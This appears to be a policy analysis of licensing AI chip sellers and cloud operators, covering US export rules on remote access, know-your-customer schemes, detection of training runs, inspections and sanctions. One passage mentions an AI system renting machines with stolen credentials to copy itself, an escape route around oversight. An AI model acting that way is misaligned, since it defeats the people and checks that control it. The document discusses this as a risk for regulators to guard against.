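BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to these countries. BIS decides case by case, considering how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The Commerce secretary can add countries to this list. The United Arab Emirates has a separate requirement, with an exception for pre-approved firms, according to Holland & Knight.

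Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parent have headquarters in the United States and the seller files monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one for the same servers. The exemption makes some sense, because American courts can easily reach the parent company. But the Texas smuggler was American too, so BIS should use the monthly reports to look for little-known US firms that suddenly start shipping chips to South-East Asia.

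### Which sellers should need a licence

In the illustrative scheme, a seller needs a limited licence if it sells one customer more than 25 million TPP in any 12 months. That is about 200 eight-chip H100 servers, or $75 million at the average value in the Shanghai filing. The diversion cases suggest that this test is too narrow. A distributor could sell 1,000 chips to each of twenty front companies and stay below the threshold, because the regulator would combine those sales only if it knew who owned the buyers. So the scheme should also count a distributor's or server maker's total sales.

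| Seller | Permission | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Designer that sells direct | Limited licence, whatever its size | Enter every chip in the registry; support location checks; check buyers |
| Server maker | Limited licence above 25 million TPP a year to one customer or in total; otherwise registration | Record which chips are in which server; check buyers |
| Distributor or reseller | Same as a server maker | Confirm each transfer; visit the delivery address for large orders |
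| Second-hand dealer | Registration, unless its sales pass the same threshold | Check each chip against a list of missing ones; record the buyer |

All four would have to report missing chips and any customer they cut off on suspicion of diversion. A chip designer needs a licence even if it sells few chips, because only the designer can build identity codes and location checks into them. Second-hand dealers mostly handle older chips in small lots, and a full investigation could push them to trade informally, where the regulator would learn nothing.

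Foreign resellers are the biggest gap. An American regulator could license Dell but not a Singapore firm that resold Dell's servers. It could require Dell to supply only resellers that use the registry and accept surprise inspections. This would give an honest reseller a reason to cooperate, but a smuggler might agree to these terms and disappear after one large order.

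## Cloud providers and data-centre operators

A seller usually loses track of a chip once the customer takes delivery. After that, the operator, the firm that runs the machines, is best placed to know who uses the chip and how much. But most developers would object if an operator looked at their code or data, so a regulator has to base what it asks of operators on what they can learn without doing so.

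### Telling training from other work

An operator has to know who pays for an account, how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long. Operators bill in chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that an operator can convert chip-hours into total operations. A customer that rents 16,000 H100s for 90 days uses about 35 million chip-hours, which is 1.2 × 10^26 operations at the chips' rated peak, or about 5 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. The operator may not know the exact utilisation, but a sensible guess should be right to within a factor of two.

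A cloud provider can't tell from a customer's bill whether 16,000 H100s were used to train a model or to answer chatbot users' questions, but the two kinds of work produce different patterns of activity. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work in step and exchange results every few seconds, so traffic inside the cluster is heavy and regular. The run continues day and night for weeks, and the software periodically saves a checkpoint of several terabytes. Chips that answer users work in small independent groups, send their output to the internet and are busiest when people are awake.

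Operators can probably use these differences to recognise a large training run, but there is little evidence that they can. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024, without reporting a test, that operators could develop suitable methods. They also listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. In 2022 researchers at MIT released measurements from a few thousand labelled jobs on a university supercomputer and invited others to identify the type of neural network each job had trained. Those jobs were tiny by frontier standards, and the people who ran them had no reason to disguise them. There seems to be no public test on a cluster of 16,000 chips, or against a customer trying to hide a run.

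Changes in how developers train models have made training harder for operators to recognise. Many developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a large number of answers and learns from the ones that score well. Writing these answers is much the same work as serving users, so part of a training run can look like a chatbot in heavy use, although the operator might notice that few of the answers leave the data centre. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described a training method that cut communication between groups of chips about 500-fold, which would make training harder to identify from network traffic. Electricity use may also become a weaker sign of training. It can rise and fall with each training step, but in 2025 engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published ways to smooth out these swings because they can disturb the grid.

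Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms if an operator applied it to every customer. Suppose an operator has 1,000 business customers, five of them training frontier models, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. The software would flag about five frontier developers and 50 other customers. If the operator first excluded everyone who rented too little compute for a frontier run, and 20 customers remained, it would expect only about one false alarm. Operators should therefore screen customers by the amount of compute they rent, then use the classifier only on those who rent enough for a frontier run.

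The contract also affects what an operator can measure. Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which they install their own software. The operator can then see billing records, power readings and network traffic, but may be unable to see what the processors are doing.

### The KYC scheme and the four roles

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them. American cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced compute. Egan and Heim proposed a KYC scheme, modelled on banking, with four parts:

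- a threshold in total operations, which the government would revise as training became more efficient
- duties to identify customers above it, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile
- a team in the Commerce Department with the expertise to run the scheme
- agreements with other countries, so that customers could not simply rent elsewhere

They opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies, arguing that it would be hard to enforce and would push customers towards Chinese or other suppliers. They also considered renting easier to control than selling, because an operator can measure what a customer rents and cut it off at any time, whereas a government cannot recall exported chips or stop a buyer from combining several small orders.

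The proposal is vague about what counts as a high-risk profile. A profile based on who owns the customer would need only identity checks, but one based on suspicious behaviour would depend on classification methods that are still unproven.

Egan and Heim also suggested that operators should check that every customer is a legal entity, so that an AI system could not rent machines and copy itself onto them. Checks at sign-up would help, but operators would learn only who opened an account. The hackers who broke into Fireworks AI entered accounts that genuine customers had opened, and an AI system with stolen credentials could do the same.

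In 2024, Heim, Egan and six others developed the idea into four roles for compute providers. They meant these roles for firms that rent out hardware for customers to use more or less as they like, not for services that only offer access to a finished model.

| Role | What the operator does | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the model, its training data and the machines | Stopping the theft of model weights | The developer's own systems may be the weak point |
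| Record keeper | Keeps high-level data on who used how much compute | Tracing a training run to a real company after an incident | False identities make the records useless |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and some of their claims | Comparing a developer's reported compute with its bills | The operator may want to please a large customer |
| Enforcer | Refuses or suspends service | Turning away a developer that lacks a required licence | Mistakes are expensive |

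Heim and colleagues saw precedents outside aviation and banking, such as laws requiring telephone companies to retain call data and cloud providers to report child sexual abuse material. Record keeping is the easiest role to add because operators already hold most of the data for billing. Enforcement needs the most caution. At $2 per chip-hour, suspending a 16,000-chip cluster for one day would waste about $770,000 of rent and delay the developer. Heim and colleagues expected operators to act as enforcers only in some cases.

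They wanted the United States to identify foreign customers first, then cover domestic customers that used frontier amounts of compute, and finally add verification and enforcement. The government had already begun work on checks for foreign customers.

### The proposed cloud rule of January 2024

On 29 January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The rule drew on a January 2021 presidential order about foreign hackers who rent American servers and an October 2023 order about AI. Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and kept the records for two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers would have had to run similar checks. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a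 large AI model with the potential to aid malicious cyber activity.

The identity checks applied no matter how little computing power a customer rented. This made sense for catching hackers, who may need only one cheap server. But frontier training takes thousands of chips, so a scheme aimed only at training has no good reason to collect the home addresses of people who rent a server for a website. Egan and Heim's threshold would have protected the privacy of almost all of them.

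The proposal never took effect. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, but not the hacking order, which he had signed at the end of his first term. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, still listed the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as unfinished in March 2025, and the department does not seem to have finalised it since.

Some of its aims survived in export policy. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added a warning sign for cloud providers to the agency's know-your-customer guidance, but BIS never enforced the rule. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the Trump administration still applied many of the same customer checks, either through agreements with particular countries or case by case. This left smaller operators with no general rule to follow, although large projects could negotiate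 such terms.

### The remote-access rule

Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become leading importers of advanced AI chips. *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard, attributes this partly to data centres that rented the chips to Chinese companies, apparently legally. BIS had once advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but it changed that position with a new rule in November 2026. BIS's announcement (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

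Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips involved, and five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks exceed the limit. A restricted company is one whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). None of the usual licence exceptions applies, and BIS decides each application on its merits.

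The words "or for" widen the rule considerably. Holland & Knight report that, according to BIS, they cover a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model on behalf of a restricted company, takes part in such training or supplies it with models. A Canadian firm that rents chips in Norway to build a model for a Chinese bank could therefore count towards the limit. An operator could hardly discover this from network traffic or electricity use, so it would have to ask the customer and rely on the customer's honesty.

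Sites that operate as one pool count together, even if only a digital connection links them and they don't share a private cable or a campus.

#### What sellers and operators must find out

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, a chip seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A seller that can't get an answer would be unwise to ship, because the operator's silence counts against the seller. Holland & Knight describes that silence as creating a presumption of knowledge, while National Law Review describes it as a red flag for the seller to resolve.

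This arrangement gives operators a reason to check their customers, but an operator may have to tell a competitor about those customers, because Nvidia both sells chips and runs a small cloud platform. A licensing regulator could avoid this by receiving the customer checks itself. The seller would then need to confirm only that the operator held a valid licence.

The rule still applies after delivery. If an operator later starts using its chips to provide restricted access above the limit, the owner, operator or other responsible party needs BIS's permission, even though the chips have not moved. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the measure as a control on operators outside the United States. BIS had little experience regulating companies' day-to-day use of chips, and its legal authority to do so is debatable.

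#### Exemption and transition

The exemption for commercial recommender systems covers only systems whose sole purpose is to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, using information such as a person's past purchases. The exemption also requires an online report about the system. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), it does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. A shopping site that added AI-written product descriptions to its recommendations could lose the exemption. Operators may struggle to notice such a change, because the customer can make it in software without renting more chips.

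Data centres that were already providing restricted access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The Vanguard USA reported that those that continue without one face future export restrictions. According to Legal 500, operators must have obtained the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it, so a slow decision by BIS could force an operator to drop customers whom BIS would have approved.

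#### The older 50% test

BIS also announced a new reading of an existing control. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" from China or another restricted country. BIS now maintains that this always included chips for a data centre where such a company had remote use of more than 50% of the total compute.

As Holland & Knight describe it, this test has no minimum size. An exporter would have needed a licence to supply a site with only 200 H100s, or about 3.2 million TPP, if one Chinese company was going to rent the whole site. BIS advises firms that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Operators and sellers who relied on its earlier advice have some reason to complain, since few would have understood the 2023 wording this way.

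#### Data centres in the United States

Neither control covers compute that a customer rents from a data centre in the United States. As Sheppard explains, the new rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip installed in Texas has not left the United States. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s there, unless sanctions or other laws forbade that particular customer. BIS may consider this less dangerous because American courts and investigators can reach the operator. But the 2024 proposal would have required checks on foreign customers at US data centres, and nothing comparable has replaced it.

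### One operator under the rule

Suppose a Japanese company operates linked data centres in Osaka and Busan with 5,000 H100s in all. Neither Japan nor South Korea is among the five countries with a separate licence requirement, so everything depends on the customers. Four of them have some connection to China:

| Customer | H100s rented | TPP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai video company, in Osaka | 400 | 6.3 million | Yes |
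| Singapore subsidiary of a Hong Kong company, in Busan | 320 | 5.1 million | Yes, because of its parent |
| Singapore AI developer training a model for a Chinese carmaker | 200 | 3.2 million | Yes, because the work is for a restricted company |
| Chinese retailer running only product recommendations | 500 | 7.9 million | No, if the retailer's system qualifies and the report is filed |

The video company and the Hong Kong subsidiary together use 11.4 million TPP, just below the limit. If the Singapore developer signs its contract in January 2027, the total rises to 14.6 million, and the operator needs permission before the work begins. The 90-day transition probably would not help, because the operator was below the limit when the rule took effect. If the developer had started in October 2026, the operator would have had until 17 February to get a licence.

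The developer is the customer most likely to escape notice, because it has no Chinese owner and its training run looks like any other. If the operator never asks who the model is for, it may pass the limit without realising, and its chip supplier will receive a customer list that appears to show 11.4 million. The retailer could cause a larger unexpected increase, since adding a generative model to its recommendations would raise the total to 22.5 million.

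The result in this example does not depend on how powerful any of the models are, and an American developer that rented the other 3,580 chips would not count at all. A supplier licence aimed at frontier AI could include the rule's questions about ownership and indirect customers, but they would have to cover every large customer, including domestic ones.

### Duties for each tier of operator

The illustrative scheme requires a full licence for operators with at least 250 million TPP, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s. These operators should identify every business customer, but the stricter duties should apply only to customers that could be training a large model. A reasonable threshold for those duties would be seven million H100-hours in 12 months. At 40% utilisation, that is about 10^25 operations, and at 2025 prices of roughly $2 to $3 an hour it would cost the customer between $14 million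 and $21 million. Customers who spend that much already negotiate contracts with the operator, so answering a few more questions should be little extra work. Operators would convert hours on newer chips to H100-hours in proportion to the chips' TPP.

A customer expecting to pass the trigger would declare its owners, what it plans to do and whether it is working for anyone else. The operator would send the declaration to the regulator and compare it with the customer's usage pattern. If a customer that had declared a chatbot service seemed to be training a model, the operator would ask for an explanation and report the mismatch if none arrived within a few days. The operator would not suspend a customer based on the classifier's output alone, so a classifier that is sometimes wrong could still be helpful.

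Operators would have to be able to suspend a customer within an hour of a written order from the regulator, and would have to save the customer's latest checkpoint first unless the order forbade it. They could suspend a customer without an order only in cases that need little judgement, such as a proven false identity or an attack in progress on other computers. Wider discretion would be dangerous where the operator competes with the customer. xAI, for example, could easily find a pretext to suspend Anthropic's use of its data centre.

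Usage records are sensitive for the same reason, since they show when a developer starts a large run, how long it lasts and when it fails. Only an operator's billing, security and compliance staff should have access to them. The regulator needs monthly totals for each large customer, not minute-by-minute readings, and it could delete the totals after a few years unless an investigation was under way. It would have no routine access to code, training data or model weights.

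The middle tier covers operators with between 25 million and 250 million TPP, mostly smaller firms that rent out AI chips. They would run the same identity checks and send the regulator a quarterly list of customers above the trigger. They would need a way to suspend a customer, but they would not need their own classification software, which many could not afford to develop. Their lists would be useful mainly when combined. If a developer rented 4,000 chips from each of five operators, each operator would see a moderately large customer, and only the regulator could see that the developer had 20,000 chips.

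Registered operators, with between 2.5 million and 25 million TPP, would keep ordinary billing records and give the regulator a customer's details on request. They are too small to host frontier training on their own, so requiring them to investigate who owns their customers would cost a lot of money and greatly reduce privacy for little benefit.

| Duty | Full licence | Limited licence | Registration |
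|---|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | All businesses; owners and ultimate users above the trigger | Same | Whoever pays |
| Report usage | Monthly, for customers above the trigger | Quarterly, for customers above the trigger | On request |
| Compare usage with declared purpose | Yes | Only if the regulator asks | No |
| Suspend a customer on a written order | Within an hour, saving its work | Within a day | As soon as practicable |

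Resellers need a separate rule, because a firm that rents 5,000 chips from a cloud provider and sublets them may have no machines to administer and so would not count as an operator. The cloud provider should either obtain declarations from the reseller's large customers or forbid it to sublet. Companies that supply themselves also need a rule. Google, for example, would record its own AI developers' use as if they were outside customers.

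### Landlords, power and cooling

Several firms may share the work of running one data centre. As Mondaq explains, the AI Diffusion Rule allowed for different parties to own the building, guard it, own the machines, protect them from hackers and use them. A licensing scheme should likewise attach duties to whoever does each job, so that a company does not become responsible for customer checks merely because it owns the land.

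A data-centre landlord knows who its tenant is, who enters the building and usually how much electricity the tenant uses, but not who rents the machines. Landlords of sites with a full licence belong in the limited tier, because they control the doors and can often cut the power. They would log every visitor, vet staff with unescorted access and warn the operator before any work that could interrupt a run. Other landlords of AI sites would only register, keep entry records and report a change of tenant. No landlord should have to infer from electricity use whether a tenant is training a model.

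Power suppliers need different treatment depending on whether they serve the public. A utility already has a regulator and cannot see anything inside the data centre, so registering it with the AI regulator as well would achieve little. The AI regulator does need the utility's meter readings to check an operator's claim that a cluster was idle. A firm that runs generators for a single AI site, as some data centres now require, should register because it can shut down the whole site and may have no other regulator monitoring its reliability.

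Thieves can also get into a network through a cooling contractor. In 2013 hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target after obtaining a refrigeration contractor's login details. The contractor did not handle card data, but its account let the hackers into Target's network. If such firms had to register, an AI regulator would know whom to call after an incident, but registration would not have prevented the theft. It would be more useful to require data-centre operators to keep cooling controls on a separate network from the machines that hold model weights.

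Registration for power and cooling suppliers should cover only firms that can shut down a licensed site, enter it unescorted or connect to its systems remotely. A pump or pipe manufacturer can do none of these things after delivery.

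## Running the scheme: powers, inspection, sanctions and costs

A regulator needs legal authority to register a cooling contractor, inspect a cloud operator or suspend a chip seller. In the United States, most of that authority does not exist yet. BIS takes its powers over advanced chips from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers exports, re-exports between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. It does not cover a sale by a server maker in Texas to a data centre in Ohio.

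### The dispute over BIS's authority

Even the November 2026 remote-access rule, which restricts how much compute foreign data centres may rent to Chinese and certain other companies, may go further than ECRA allows. For years BIS advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this position through three advisory opinions. In 2009 BIS concluded that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer creates data on its machines and sends it abroad, and in 2011 that the provider therefore needs no export licence for foreign IT staff who can see such data. In 2014 it concluded that software is not exported when people use it in the cloud without downloading it. The opinions were narrow, but cloud companies built their businesses around them.

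The Vanguard USA reported that BIS now describes the remote-access rule as a "logical extension" of its existing controls. ECRA lets BIS control transfers within a foreign country, and BIS counts changing a chip's use to a restricted one as such a transfer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) instead interprets the rule as a license requirement for services that firms provide using the chips.

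BIS's past conduct weakens its case. WilmerHale points out that the agency supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS had no authority to require a licence. A court could disagree with both, but since a 2024 Supreme Court decision it would not have to defer to BIS's new reading either.

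BIS probably has a strong legal case when a seller ships chips to a data centre that the seller knows will serve restricted companies, because the agency has long controlled exports by their end use. Its case is weaker against operators whose chips arrived lawfully before the rule. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that these operators' licences would lift.

Nobody seems to have challenged the rule in court by early December 2026. Companies usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but ECRA exempts BIS from most of it. A challenger would therefore have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside the statute or violated the Constitution. A foreign operator that needs more American chips also has a reason not to sue the agency that licenses them.

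### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported in mid-November that the Senate had not. Unless it is enacted first, the bill will lapse with other unfinished bills in early January 2027. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate.

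The House text would let BIS control a foreign person's access over a network to any item under US jurisdiction if its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Chips inside the United States are under US jurisdiction, so BIS could require a licence before a Chinese company rented H100s in Texas. The November rule doesn't require one. The Senate text is more specific and mentions training models that could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, or that could conduct cyberattacks or abusive surveillance.

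The annual defence bill might supply part of this power first. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers wanted to attach other bills to it, including a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would ban Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. It is unclear whether that language survived the final negotiations.

Neither these measures nor the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would cover an American developer that rents compute from an American operator. The act would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, and a provider that earned a lot from a suspicious customer would be the least likely to report it.

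### What a domestic law would need

The Commerce Department can already restrict US sales of information technology linked to foreign adversaries, through a programme run by an office within BIS. Since March 2025 it has restricted the import and sale of some internet-connected vehicles and parts tied to China or Russia (Mondaq, *Congress Introduces Legislation To Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime*, 2026). David Feith, a former National Security Council official, wants the department to use the same power for AI data centres. In Senate testimony, he listed Chinese power inverters, transformers, optical components and servers as equipment that could be compromised or controlled remotely (Feith, 2026).

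That power could keep a suspect electrical transformer out of a data centre. But it applies only where there is a foreign link, so it could not make an American cloud operator prove that it was competent or solvent.

The government has also tried to collect information about domestic compute. President Biden's 2023 AI order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require owners of very large clusters to report their location and capacity. The order, which President Trump later revoked, could not have supported a licence, because the power to require information doesn't include the power to refuse permission.

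A supplier licence would therefore need a new statute. The statute would have to make unlicensed supply an offence, set out the formula for the tiers and forbid frontier developers from using unlicensed suppliers. It would also have to protect the trade secrets that suppliers hand over.

The inspection power needs careful drafting because the Constitution limits searches of business premises. The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but in 2015 it refused to treat hotels as one of them. Congress could make inspection a condition of the licence and give the regulator a quick way to get a warrant. A supplier that refused entry would then risk suspension, and inspectors would not need to enter by force without a judge's approval.

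### From application to appeal

The table adds deadlines and inspections to the illustrative scheme.

| Stage | Full licence | Limited licence | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Within 180 days | Within 60 days | Firm may trade once it files, unless the regulator objects |
| If the regulator is late | Temporary licence that excludes frontier training | Temporary licence | Not applicable |
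| Routine inspections | Two a year, one without warning | One every two years on average, at random | None, unless a report looks wrong |
| Renewal | Every three years | Every five years | Yearly confirmation of details |
| Appeal | Independent tribunal, then a court | Same | Same |

Applicants for a full licence could file before construction and add staff names and test results later. The regulator would then investigate during construction, so a slow decision would be less likely to leave finished machines idle. The last inspection would still have to wait until the machines were running, because the regulator could not test live controls before then.

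Most licence conditions should be standard, so that one cloud operator doesn't get different duties from another because it has better lawyers. The remote-access rule's reporting duty for some exporters is a usable model. According to National Law Review, the report is due on the first business day of the following month and lists the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity. If the regulator wanted to add a condition for one supplier, it would have to give written reasons.

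Events such as a change of owner, a serious security breach or the arrival of a frontier model's weights should reopen a licence before its renewal date. Waiting three years to examine a new owner would defeat much of the purpose of the original investigation.

Suppliers would need stronger appeal rights than export law provides, because a firm that loses its licence to operate may have no customers left, whereas a firm that loses an export licence may still have others. Under export law, a refused applicant can appeal within the Commerce Department but has little chance of success in court. The tribunal could decide urgent cases within 14 days, and a suspension would normally not take effect until it had ruled, unless the supplier posed an immediate danger.

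The regulator should also publish a log of its contacts with licensees. Lau and colleagues summarise New York Times reporting that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce then passed the case to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and he may be right, but a log would make such claims easier to check. Commerce added Megaspeed to its export blacklist on 23 November 2026, about a year after passing on the case.

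### How many people it would take

BIS shows how easily a licensing agency can fall behind. In the early 2020s it handled about 40,000 export licence applications a year with fewer than 600 staff. Its budget was about $191 million in both fiscal 2024 and 2025. A 1995 presidential order normally gives the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president.

The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is patchier but discouraging. In October 2025 the National Foreign Trade Council, a lobby group with Oracle and Amazon on its board, complained that thousands of applications worth billions of dollars had piled up. The group wanted looser controls, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But Reuters had separately reported thousands of stalled applications that August, along with "near paralysis" at the licensing agency (*US business lobby urges Trump to end new curbs on exports to China*,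 2025). There seem to be no recent public figures on how long applications for AI chips take.

A few applications can matter more than thousands of routine ones, so the number of applications is a poor measure of what is at stake. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, but had cleared only about two dozen Chinese companies as H200 buyers or server assemblers.

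A supplier regulator would have far fewer files but more work on each. As a guess, suppose that in its first year an American scheme handled 60 full licences at 3,000 staff hours each, 300 limited licences at 300 hours each and 2,000 registrations at 4 hours each. The total would be 278,000 hours. At 1,600 working hours a year, that is about 175 people, or 285 if the full-licence investigations took twice as long as planned. Registrations account for only 3% of the 278,000 hours, so cutting the lowest tier would save very little staff time.

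Finding qualified inspectors could be harder than paying them. Someone who can judge whether a cluster is properly isolated could earn much more at a cloud company. The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes a bill that would let BIS recruit up to 25 specialists at a time from outside the civil service, for up to five years each. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes another that would raise the agency's funding and create technical advisory committees on chips and AI. Both bills would help, although 25 specialists would fill only a seventh of the posts in the example, and committee members from industry might have to judge their competitors.

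A third bill would extend the time limit for export cases from five years to ten, because smuggling often takes more than five years to uncover. False reports to a supplier regulator would be similarly slow to uncover, so the regulator should keep monthly usage totals for at least as long as it can prosecute. This would mean holding sensitive records for longer than privacy and security alone would justify.

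### Punishing a supplier that others depend on

Immediate suspension, the regulator's most severe sanction, would often do the most damage to people who had done nothing wrong. Suspending an operator with 50,000 H100s would deprive its customers of about $2.4 million of computing time a day, at $2 per chip-hour. Customers could copy a petabyte of data elsewhere in less than a day over a 100-gigabit connection, but finding another 50,000 chips could take months.

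The United States learned this when it sanctioned ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In April 2018 BIS barred the company from buying American parts for seven years, after ZTE lied about how it had disciplined staff for earlier export violations. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks, and mobile networks that used its equipment could no longer count on it for repairs. BIS lifted the ban after three months, once ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and agreed to keep a compliance team chosen by BIS in place for ten years.

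The milder settlement gave BIS more lasting control over ZTE than the ban had, though ZTE might not have accepted it without the ban. A regulator therefore needs a credible severe sanction and several weaker ones that it would be willing to use.

| Sanction | Who bears most of the cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Supplier and its shareholders | Late or false reports |
| Ban on new customers or machines | Supplier, and customers that planned to expand | Weak controls that need months to repair |
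| Appointed monitor | Supplier, which pays for it | Managers whom the regulator no longer trusts |
| Staged withdrawal | Supplier, then customers as they move | A firm that cannot or will not improve |
| Immediate suspension | Customers | A theft or attack in progress |

Fines are easy to impose but can easily be set too low. Senate bill S.5616 provides for fines of $1 million a day, while the EU's formula for critical bank suppliers would have allowed about $17 million a day for Amazon in 2024. Over the six-month maximum, the EU fine would total $3.2 billion, less than 5% of Amazon's operating profit for the year. Under export law, BIS may fine a company up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction. This would hurt a reseller that smuggled $100 million of servers much more than a fixed fine would.

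A ban on growth has worked on a very large bank. In 2018 the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from increasing its total assets after staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Existing customers kept their accounts, but the bank lost business because of the limit until the Fed lifted it in 2025. The same sanction might hurt an AI operator sooner, because its chips would soon be outdated if it couldn't install new ones. But seven years is a long time to leave weak security in place, so the regulator would need to set a deadline after which it would impose a harsher sanction.

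Monitors and staged withdrawal suit suppliers with few substitutes. A monitor could approve every change to the systems that hold model weights while the machines kept running. If the firm still fell short, the regulator could first forbid new contracts, then give existing customers perhaps six months to leave. It could also put a temporary manager in charge. When the British energy supplier Bulb collapsed in 2021, a court-appointed administrator used government money to keep it running for over a year, until a competitor took over its customers.

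Even an urgent case rarely requires the regulator to shut down a whole company. If someone was copying model weights from one cluster, inspectors could isolate that cluster and leave the operator's other sites running. A US regulator could realistically use no more against TSMC than fines, a monitor at its American plant and conditions in its customers' contracts.

### Who would pay, and who might gain

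The direct costs look small compared with what suppliers spend on hardware. If each member of staff cost the regulator $250,000 a year, a full investigation of 3,000 hours would cost about $470,000. At the average server price in the Shanghai filing, the 16,000 H100s at the smallest full-licence site would cost about $760 million. A fee that covered the whole investigation would add 0.06% to that. The supplier's own compliance work would cost more, especially meeting the higher security levels.

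If those 16,000 chips sat idle for six months while the regulator finished its work, the operator would lose about $140 million in rent, roughly 300 times the fee. Suppliers should therefore prefer a well-staffed regulator with high fees to a slow one with low fees.

Large firms can absorb both costs more easily, so licensing could harm competition. One complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule was that it favoured the biggest American cloud companies. A trusted US firm could place at most 7% of its AI compute in any one country outside the allied group, so larger firms could place more there. For a company with Google's share of world compute at the end of 2025, 7% would have been about 200,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. An American start-up with 20,000 H100s could have placed only 1,400 in that country, too few for most large customers. A local company would have started with a limit of about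 40,000 chips under its own authorisation.

The rule's defenders could reply that it aimed to keep most frontier compute in the United States and its allies, and that its percentage limits restricted the biggest companies' total spending abroad more than anyone else's. The rule also had an exception for small orders. Microsoft did not want the rule, even though it may have benefited from it. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had signalled to 120 countries that they could not necessarily count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody can measure its effect on competition. A supplier licence could avoid the problem by dropping quotas, since a firm's size has little to do with whether it is fit to operate.

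Evidence from other industries suggests some effect on entry and prices, but it rarely isolates the licence:

- The United States gained over 100 new banks a year before the 2008 financial crisis and only seven in total from 2009 to 2013. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimated that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because of low interest rates and a weak economy.
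- After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15%. Google and Facebook gained market share, according to research by Garrett Johnson and colleagues, though the overall effects faded by the end of that year.
- A 2015 White House report on licensed occupations, such as hairdressing, found price increases of between 3% and 16% in the studies it reviewed. These licences cover individuals, and many of the jobs carry little risk to the public.

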